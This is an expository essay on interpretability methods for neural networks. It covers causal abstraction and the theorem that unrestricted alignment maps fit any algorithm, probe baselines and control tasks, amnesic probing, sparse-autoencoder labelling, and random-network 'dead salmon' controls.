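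Other philosophers hold that computation requires representation. The slogan "no computation without representation" comes from Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), and Michael Rescorla argued in 2013 that it is true of many important cases in cognitive science. The small equality network illustrates a possible reason for this view. In the scheme, an output of zero means yes. Suppose it means no instead, and the circuit's last comparison is replaced by its opposite, which gives 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ. The condition $\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$ still holds for every intervention. The causal structure alone therefore doesn't settle whether the network tests if the pairs are alike or if they are unlike. If those are different computations, what the output stands for must be part of what distinguishes them.

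Geiger, Wu and colleagues take the meaning of a network's inputs and outputs to be settled by how people train and use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard present their principle as at most an account of "syntactic" implementation, which leaves room for other notions that involve meaning. Fodor and Rescorla could accept the principle on that reading, but they would still disagree with Geiger, Harding and Icard about the states between input and output. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that once the inputs and outputs have a meaning, an intermediate state such as $(h_3, h_4)$ gets its meaning from its causal role in the algorithm, so one has to find the algorithm first. But if an algorithm is partly defined by what its states represent, one can't identify it without already knowing what those states mean.

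## Theory: why an unrestricted mapping proves too much

The principle of "no computation without abstraction" allows any translation between a network and an algorithm, however complicated. Philosophers found problems with this kind of freedom long before anyone applied it to neural networks. An early account of computation held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states, and the system passes through its states in the right order. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) attacked such accounts with "triviality arguments", which conclude that almost any object meets these conditions for almost any computation.

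Suppose a stone warms up in the sun and is at 10, 11, 12 and 13 degrees at four successive moments. If we call 10 and 12 "on" and 11 and 13 "off", the stone has gone through the states of a blinking light. With different labels, it would have gone through four steps of a chess program. Both labellings rely only on the fact that the stone never repeated a temperature.

As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe them, these arguments treat a computation as a sequence of undivided states and put almost no conditions on the mapping. David Chalmers (1996) replied that a computation's state is a list of components, that each component needs its own part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among those parts must mirror the relations among the components. To run the equality circuit, the stone would need separate parts for $B_1$, $B_2$ and the answer, and changing the part for $B_1$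 alone would have to change the part for the answer as the circuit predicts. A list of the stone's temperatures includes neither separate parts nor causal relations among them.

Causal abstraction makes Chalmers's demand exact, but a theorem from July 2025 shows that it is still vulnerable to triviality arguments.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a network solves a task, then under five assumptions any algorithm for that task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. The map consists of one function per layer, and each function only has to be invertible, not linear, smooth or even continuous. Under this map, every interchange intervention produces the output that the algorithm predicts, even when the replacement values come from runs that already included an intervention.

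The assumptions are as follows.

1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, which are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, and of digital images.
2. The network is *injective* up to every layer. Two different inputs never produce the same activations, so no layer loses any information about the input.
3. Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each possible output, some list of activations in that layer makes it the clear winner. This can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.
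4. The algorithm fits into the network. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in an order that respects the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem is sometimes summarised as "any network implements any algorithm", which is slightly too strong because the fifth assumption requires the algorithm and the network to agree on all ordinary inputs. But researchers use causal abstraction to choose between algorithms that behave identically, and the theorem implies that an unrestricted alignment map can't help them choose.

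The result depends heavily on the second assumption. The hand-built equality network violates it, because (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give four zeros in the first layer. Suppose an algorithm stores a copy of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. With (0, 0, 0, 0) as base and (1, 1, 1, 1) as source, this algorithm predicts "no" after the swap, because the first pair no longer matches. In the network, the swap replaces zeros with zeros, so the output stays "yes". No alignment map can change that, however complex it is, because the first layer has lost the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

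Large networks seem to lose much less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations, with probability 1 when its weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, as they are before training. They also checked 1,280,000 random inputs on the small trained network in their experiments, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

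### How the proof builds the map

The proof constructs the map layer by layer from complete knowledge of the network. The network for "P and Q" is small enough to do this by hand. It has two hidden units and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$.

A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes $S$, which is true if P and Q are equal, and then outputs "true" if $S$ and P are both true. It always gives the right answer, but nothing in the network looks like a test of whether P and Q are equal.

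| Input (P, Q) | Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | Number | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | true |
| (1, 0) | (0.94, 0.34) | 2 | false |
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 3 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 4 | true |

Suppose we number the four states and use that number for both new coordinates, so that (0.94, 0.34) becomes (2, 2). We assign the first coordinate to $S$ and leave the second unassigned. Either coordinate alone now identifies the whole input, so we can look up $S$ in the table, where 1 and 4 mean true and 2 and 3 mean false.

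Next we swap $S$, with (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The new coordinates are (1, 2). Every ordinary input has two equal coordinates, so this pair can only come from a swap, and it identifies the inputs involved. The source supplies $S$ = true and the base supplies $P$ = true, so the algorithm predicts "true".

The network must also give the right output for each mixed pair. For (1, 2), we can choose activations that no ordinary input produces and that give the output "true", such as (5, 5), and define the map so that (1, 2) translates back to (5, 5). There are twelve mixed pairs like this one. Three need activations that give "true" and nine need activations that give "false", and there are more than enough unused activations of both kinds. The IIA is then 100%, and the map is invertible.

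A rotation can't achieve this. The swap above leaves $h_1 + h_2$ at about 1.35 or less at any angle, so the network outputs "false".

The full proof does the same with infinitely many inputs. The inputs are countable and the real numbers aren't, so every coordinate can take a different value for each state. Because the network is continuous, any activations that clearly produce the wanted output are surrounded by a small region of activations that also produce it, and this region always contains enough unused points for the proof. The spare coordinates carry all the information forward to later layers.

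The unrestricted map itself computes the algorithm's answer, then finds activations that make the network output it. The same construction works for any other algorithm that solves the task.

All of this assumes that activations are real numbers with unlimited digits. Sutter and colleagues note that their argument for injectivity ignores floating-point precision, the limited number of digits that a chip stores. The numbering trick ignores it too. A 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values, so one coordinate can't give each of a million texts its own number. Limited precision probably doesn't remove the problem with unrestricted causal abstraction, since a variable can occupy several coordinates and any real test uses finitely many inputs. But the theorem is about the network's equations, and applying it to the hardware description would require a further argument.

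### Training the maps

A map that exists on paper might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The *identity* map leaves the activations alone, and a search assigns individual units to each variable. The *linear* map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), as in distributed alignment search. The *non-linear* map is a reversible network. In its usual form, such a network splits the activations into two halves $u$ and $v$ and computes

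$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small trained networks. Subtracting the same terms in the opposite order recovers $u$ and $v$, so each step is invertible however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. Stacking more steps, or making them wider, gives a more powerful map.

The first task was hierarchical equality again, with a trained network of three layers and 16 units per layer that was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the results resembled the original ones. The algorithm with two comparisons aligned well with the early layers and much less well with the third. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. This suggests that the low score in layer 3 in the earlier experiments reflects where a *rotation* can separate the two comparisons, more than where the network combines them. That may still be worth knowing.

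More worryingly, the IIA exceeded 80% in an untrained network with random weights when the most complex map was used. These scores come from held-out examples, so the map had not simply memorised its training set.

For the algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, with every kind of map, although according to the theorem a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues found that the non-linear map didn't get above 55% even on its own training examples when there were the usual 1,280,000 of them, but reached over 99% when there were only 1,000. It probably failed on the larger set because the reversible network was too small for the enormous lookup table that the proof requires.

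Their measurements suggest why this table is so hard to learn. They measured the distance between the closest two inputs that share both comparison results, and between the closest two whose results differ. Among the raw inputs, the first distance was about half the second. By the third layer, it was roughly 45 times smaller. The network had squeezed inputs with the same results together without merging them, so a map has to pick up tiny differences to recover the first object. I think this is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who wants alignment scores to mean something, because the difficulty of finding a map here reflects what training did to the activations.

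### Language models that can't do the task

The second task was *indirect object identification*. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later continues "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The algorithm outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models from 2023, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They intervened in the middle layer. Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but with a non-linear map the algorithm aligned with models of all sizes. It also aligned perfectly with every model when the weights were still random. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their random versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest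 that these small models saturate late in training, so their activations all point in similar directions and are harder for the map to separate.

For the 410M model, they also tracked the scores through training. The model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached a perfect score only at the end.

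The theorem doesn't apply to models that fail the task, because they violate its fifth assumption, and its conclusion is false for them. If the base and the source are the same text, the swap changes nothing, and any invertible map returns the original activations. The model then gives its usual wrong answer, while the algorithm gives the right one. Such a model can still have a perfect IIA because the score averages over swaps between different texts, where the map can be chosen to produce activations that lead to the right name.

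The random models are therefore easy to catch by running them without any intervention. This check doesn't help with a capable model, though. The 410M model passes it, and by the theorem, every algorithm for the task can be made to fit a model that passes. The random models mainly show how much of the fit a trained map can produce by itself.

### Can new inputs expose a contrived map?

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting. They stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. Perhaps, then, researchers should believe an alignment only if it continues to work on inputs that weren't used to find it.

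The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Ordinary held-out examples didn't expose the maps for random models, but a harder test did. When the training and test texts had no names in common, the non-linear map for the name task failed on the test texts. It had presumably learned something about particular names instead of the difference between ABAB and ABBA.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason for relying on tests like this. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we expect her to manage the task with arrows too, and if she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. A mapping can support such predictions only if new inputs also produce, in the right way, the states it picks out.

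The "P and Q" network illustrates the difference. If the inputs are 0 or 1.1 instead of 0 or 1, the network still gives the right answers, and the original rotation still recovers the two inputs, so swapping P works as before. But the table for $S$ has no rows for the new activations. The theorem guarantees that a larger table exists, but whoever writes it must already know the right answers.

However, the reliability of this test depends on the choice of new inputs, and a rotation can fit something that exists only in a narrow set of examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise this worry about supervised methods in general, including distributed alignment search. They also overstate how far learnability protects us. They report that Sutter and colleagues found the maps strikingly hard to identify and could not extract them from multi-layered networks. That matches the results for the algorithm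 that stores the first object, but for the algorithm with two comparisons and for the name task, Sutter and colleagues found nearly perfect maps in networks with several layers.

### The case for linear maps

Another way to avoid this problem is to restrict the map from the beginning. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations, such as directions, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents. If this is right, a rotation is enough to find a variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace the idea to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1986, and most work on causal abstraction in language models assumes it. The identity map corresponds to a stricter hypothesis, in which individual neurons have a special status, and the unrestricted map to a laxer one, in which the encoding can have any shape.

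There is a reasonable argument for restricting the mapping to linear maps. A layer typically reads the previous layer's activations by taking weighted sums of them. If a quantity lies along a direction, one weighted sum recovers it, so the rest of the network can easily use it. The table's numbering for $S$ is the opposite extreme. $S$ is true for 1 and 4 and false for 2 and 3, and the network's output depends only on $h_1 + h_2$, so no later step uses anything like $S$. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe this in terms of states that are "native" to how a system works, and cautiously suggest that it might motivate linear maps.

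Whether networks keep to linear encodings is an open question, and part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues list several findings as strong evidence of non-linear encoding, among them that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard instead describe the circle as a multi-dimensional linear feature. A rotation can align the plane of the circle with two coordinates, and swapping both coordinates then swaps the day. A linear alignment map can therefore handle the circle, provided the variable may occupy more than one coordinate.

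Other encodings are harder to treat as linear. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as an order of magnitude, so several symbols could lie on the same line and differ only in scale. No rotation gives each position its own coordinates. Geiger, Harding and Icard count this as clearly non-linear, but in 2025 they knew of no example of a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Most of the searches used linear methods, which makes the lack of examples weaker evidence that no such encodings exist.

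The same problem makes it hard to use alignment scores to test the linear hypothesis, because a method that assumes linear encoding can't provide independent evidence for it. Sutter and colleagues suggest comparing several kinds of map. In the 410M model, the linear map's score rose with the model's ability, whereas the eight-layer map's score was high throughout. They say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis for this task, but they can't formalise the intuition. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

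A linear map might miss information that the network stores in another form, but a map complex enough to find it might create the result itself. This is the "dilemma" in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. Researchers who train probes had a similar dispute about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it. Researchers can at least report how the score depends on the map's complexity and compare this with a random network. For the 410M model, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training, which the eight-layer map's score alone would not have shown. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for weighing accuracy against complexity, and recommend deciding case by case.

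### A recipe for control

Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments, but they also see something positive in it. For any change to a variable of the algorithm, the proof specifies a change to the network with the same effect on the output. These changes are modular, so one can alter one variable without changing the others. On Woodward's interventionist standard, a good explanation should provide this sort of control. They also compare the theorem with results on "internal models", such as Conant and Ashby's from 1970, which people usually welcome and which say that an agent that behaves successfully must have a certain internal structure.

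To make $S$ true when the input is (1, 0), the experimenter looks up (5, 5) in the table and inserts it, and the network outputs "true". But an experimenter who only wanted that output could have inserted (5, 5) without mentioning $S$. The link between $S$ and the output is in the table, and whoever wrote the table had to run the algorithm first. The experimenter is therefore controlling the network's output, using the algorithm to decide which output to produce. I doubt that this explains why the network gives the answers it does when nobody intervenes. Geiger, Harding and Icard have a related concern that some of the required changes may be too complex for anyone to compute or carry out.

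The theorem also affects claims about what a network represents. If intermediate states get their content from their causal role in an algorithm, then a network that implements every algorithm for its task represents every quantity that any of those algorithms computes along the way, and the claim "the network represents $S$" is uninformative. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention two possible repairs: limiting which physical states may count as carrying a representation, or finding an account of content that doesn't depend on causal role alone. They don't commit to either, and they expect the right restrictions to differ between systems such as brains and artificial networks.

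### Which changes of coordinates are safe

In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (October 2026), Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger also study the restriction on the mapping, but they start with an abstraction that is already correct. Each concept has its own *block*, a group of coordinates, and an intervention always sets a whole block. They ask how much one can re-express the coordinates without destroying this arrangement.

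A change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if it applies an invertible change inside each block and then reorders the coordinates, keeping track of which block each one belongs to. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

Their counterexample has two blocks of one binary variable each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which stand for two concepts. Let the new coordinates be

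$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. This is invertible, so no information is lost. But the first concept is now $y_1 \oplus y_2$, and reading it requires both coordinates. The old intervention "set $x_1$ to 0" becomes "copy $y_2$ into $y_1$", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value. The algorithm and the network still agree about the effects of matching interventions, but the concepts no longer have separate places in the network.

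The guarantee covers every abstraction on the given blocks at once, but a particular abstraction can still hold after a change outside the safe class. For example, suppose the first concept is $x_1 \oplus x_2$. XORing a variable $x_3$ from another block into both $x_1$ and $x_2$ doesn't change the concept's value, because the two copies of $x_3$ cancel.

This gives a precise reason to distrust the numbering in the table for $S$. If the two blocks are the inputs P and Q, which the 20° rotation recovers, the numbering mixes them, because each new coordinate depends on both. The theorem allows arbitrarily complicated changes within a block but rules out even simple mixing between blocks. However, what counts as mixing depends entirely on the choice of blocks. If the blocks were the individual units $h_1$ and $h_2$, the rotation itself would count as unsafe mixing. Zaghw and colleagues assume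 that the blocks and a correct abstraction are given, and leave finding them to future work.

Under their own assumptions, some methods for learning representations can recover blocks, though the blocks may be reordered and each may undergo an invertible change inside it. The theorem allows both changes, along with some others. With these methods, different training runs may produce different coordinates inside a block, but an intervention on the whole block should keep its meaning. Zaghw and colleagues tried this with artificial data from two pairs of hidden factors. They trained autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) whose structure matched how they generated the data. One served as a reference, and they trained ten more to receive interventions from it. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to keep.

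They then changed one factor by editing a block in the reference model, and used fitted maps between matching blocks to transfer the edit to the other four. The results were close to what the true generator produced for the same change, with a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstructing unedited data. The setting was easy because the experimenters knew the true factors and used labelled examples to match blocks to concepts. In a language model, the true factors are unknown, so evidence for a particular set of blocks has to come from experiments on the model itself.

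## Decoding studies: what can be read from activations

In a decoding study, researchers record a model's activations without changing them and try to use them to predict some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a review or the part of speech of a word. On Pearl's ladder of causation, the results are evidence of association. Much of the debate about these studies since 2019 has been about which baselines a score must beat to be meaningful.

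### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for the film reviews, a researcher might run the frozen model on 2,000 labelled reviews and save the layer-12 activations $h$ for each. She fits the probe on 1,500 of them and keeps 500 for testing. A linear probe computes

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b),$$

where $z$ is the label and softmax converts one score per label into probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ but leaves the model alone. The probe's accuracy is the share of the 500 test reviews for which its most probable label is correct.

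A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a probe scored 94% at labelling named entities (people, places, companies and so on), but 86% of the words in the data have the same label, so a probe could score 86% without using the activations.

Even a probe that clearly beats its baseline shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe that reads layer 12 would score the same if someone deleted every later layer.

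### Harding's three criteria

When a probe decodes a property well, researchers often write that the model "represents" the property, which is a stronger claim than that it can be decoded. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science to language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all three.

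- **Information:** the activations bear information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding doesn't offer these as a full definition, since philosophers still disagree about the details. One of her invented examples shows why all three might matter. A version of BERT trained further to judge grammar wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. That suggestion explains the mistake only if BERT's activations carry information about parts of speech, if BERT uses that information to judge grammar, and if the information can be wrong.

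A probe alone can show only that the information criterion is met. When it returns "verb" for a noun, either the activations encode the wrong label or the probe has misread them, and its output is the same in both cases. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system, working as usual, to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Testing for this requires changing the activations. She tests use with an intervention that ablates the information, and misrepresentation with interventions that modify or correct it.

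Two other papers omit the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its purposes but has close counterparts of the other two. Even without the third condition, a successful probe isn't enough to show a representation, because the network must also use the information.

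### Control tasks

Even the information criterion is harder to apply than it looks, because a powerful probe with enough training data might learn to solve the task itself, using the activations only to identify each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this.

They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so every "dog" might count as an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

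| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units is almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo's activations. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

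Selectivity can also change a conclusion about which layer of a model encodes a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

The control drew two objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real tags. That small gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answer to a random task. This doubt seems justified, since a word's random tag depends only on the word, and activations usually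 reveal which word it is.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) goes further and denies any difference between reading a property and learning the task. Processing a sentence can't add information about it, and under a mild assumption BERT loses none, so its activations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the original sentence does. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the best probe they can build. But if a layer loses nothing, as Sutter and colleagues argued for transformers, then every layer contains as much information about any property of the text as the text itself does, even in an untrained model. Layers then differ in how easily a probe can extract the property, which depends on which probes are allowed. A control task is a rough way to check how much the probe itself contributes.

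The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, and takes high selectivity to show that the representation encodes the property. This is a bit too strong, because the control task rules out only one alternative explanation, that the probe memorised a word list. Other explanations need different controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether patching with a given activation will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for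 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT uses what probes find. Their method, *amnesic probing*, has these steps.

1. Train a linear probe for the property, for example part of speech.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the probe relied on are gone. For a single direction $w$, this is the earlier edit to the film review with the target chosen so that $w \cdot a' = 0$.
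3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does more than one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Give the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how much worse the predictions get.

Removing directions could do damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The results below are for BERT's final layer when the word to be predicted was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

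| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (e.g. subject, object) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
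| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

In the two phrase-boundary rows, the probe easily finds the boundaries, with 85% and 83% accuracy against a baseline of about 59%, yet removing the boundary information does not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy for a property doesn't guarantee that the model uses it later. They found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties, but six properties are too few to establish much either way.

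Removing random directions reproduces most of the largest drop in the table. Removing dependency labels lowers word prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%, but BERT has only 768 numbers per word at this point, and removing 738 random directions lowers accuracy to 12%. The evidence that BERT uses fine part-of-speech tags is much stronger, because removing them lowers accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions does. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, accuracy was 4.67% after removing either dependency labels or random directions, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

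Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing them now lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Even when removal does no damage, that is weak evidence that BERT doesn't use the boundaries. It may have used them in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, or it may store them in a non-linear form that the procedure doesn't remove.

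### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

A probe can find only the concepts that researchers choose to test for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to list a model's concepts without choosing them beforehand. They are motivated by the *superposition hypothesis*, that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each concept a direction and using few of them at a time. If so, individual neurons will respond to several unrelated things, and researchers need to find the directions instead.

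The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_m$, nearly all of them zero. A decoder has one direction $d_j$ for each coefficient and adds them up to approximate the original:

$$h \approx \hat h = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j\, d_j .$$

In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j |c_j|$. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second is the penalty that favours few active entries. A variant called TopK keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. Researchers call each entry of the list a *feature*. A typical list for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has 73,728 entries.

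Nobody can label that many features by hand, so another language model labels them. It reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. To score the description, a model uses it to predict where the feature is active in other text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies a version of this test to the neurons of a model designed to have few active at once. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and then used it to sort 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 87% correctly, compared with 57% for the neurons of a small ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

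The score measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity. A feature that activates on every occurrence of one word gets a high score, even if the network has done nothing with the word.

### Interpretable features from random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to models that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK autoencoders on several versions of each:

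- the normal trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for each word or word fragment at the input;
- a control in which every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers, so that no word had a stable embedding.

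Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested labels for 100 features sampled from each autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control, in which words had no stable embeddings, stayed near chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively badly, which fits an earlier result in which the scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Most of the apparent interpretability in the random models probably comes from word identity, because scores collapsed only in the control.

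In two examples, the labelling model assigned a meaning to a feature that tracks a string of letters. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was most active on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. Its automatic label began with nouns for people who train others, which doesn't fit the shoes. In a re-randomised model, a feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its label described people with authority or possessions.

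Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many words and still matched their labels. In random models, each feature's activity stayed concentrated on about one word, and features with a wider spread tended to match their labels less well. So trained models contain something that random ones lack, but the average label score doesn't show it. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

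*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. It trained autoencoders on real language models but kept the decoder directions or the encoder at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. The constraints were looser than they sound, because the other parts could still learn and, in one version, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, which let training add a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. The result mainly shows that the usual scores are insensitive to where the directions point.

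Their test on artificial data is more direct because they knew the true directions. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more frequent than others. All four autoencoder designs reconstructed the data equally well, accounting for 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and it recovered nearly all the directions when they were equally frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well whether or not it finds the features.

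### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that apparently responded to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025 (since revised), argues that interpretability has the same problem. It uses "dead salmon" to mean an analysis that returns an explanation from a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

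Its opening example uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each sentence and layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the words, then did two analyses.

For the first analysis, they took the *principal components* of each layer, the directions along which its activations vary most, and correlated each one with the sentiment label. They marked every correlation with $p < 0.05$ and deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests. About one in twenty unrelated components would pass by chance, so 200 tests would give about ten false positives. A Bonferroni correction, a well-known fix for this statistical mistake, would divide the threshold by 200, and they expect that correlations this weak wouldn't survive it.

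They also trained a simple probe, which predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with what the paper calls nontrivial accuracy. A correction for multiple tests isn't much help here, because the accuracy needn't be luck. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an analysis can go wrong:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
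- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when someone looks for a direction but the network uses a curve.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, like verdict and genre when every comedy got praise.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A researcher measures whether a concept is linearly decodable and reports that the network computes it.

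The random BERT case involves both estimation error and the mismatch. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and randomised controls can deal with much of the mismatch. Randomised controls do not remove non-identifiability, which is the deeper problem according to the paper.

### Choosing a randomised control

The basic control runs the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ is the score, the estimated probability of doing this well without the trained weights is

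$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random copies scoring at least } T\}}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

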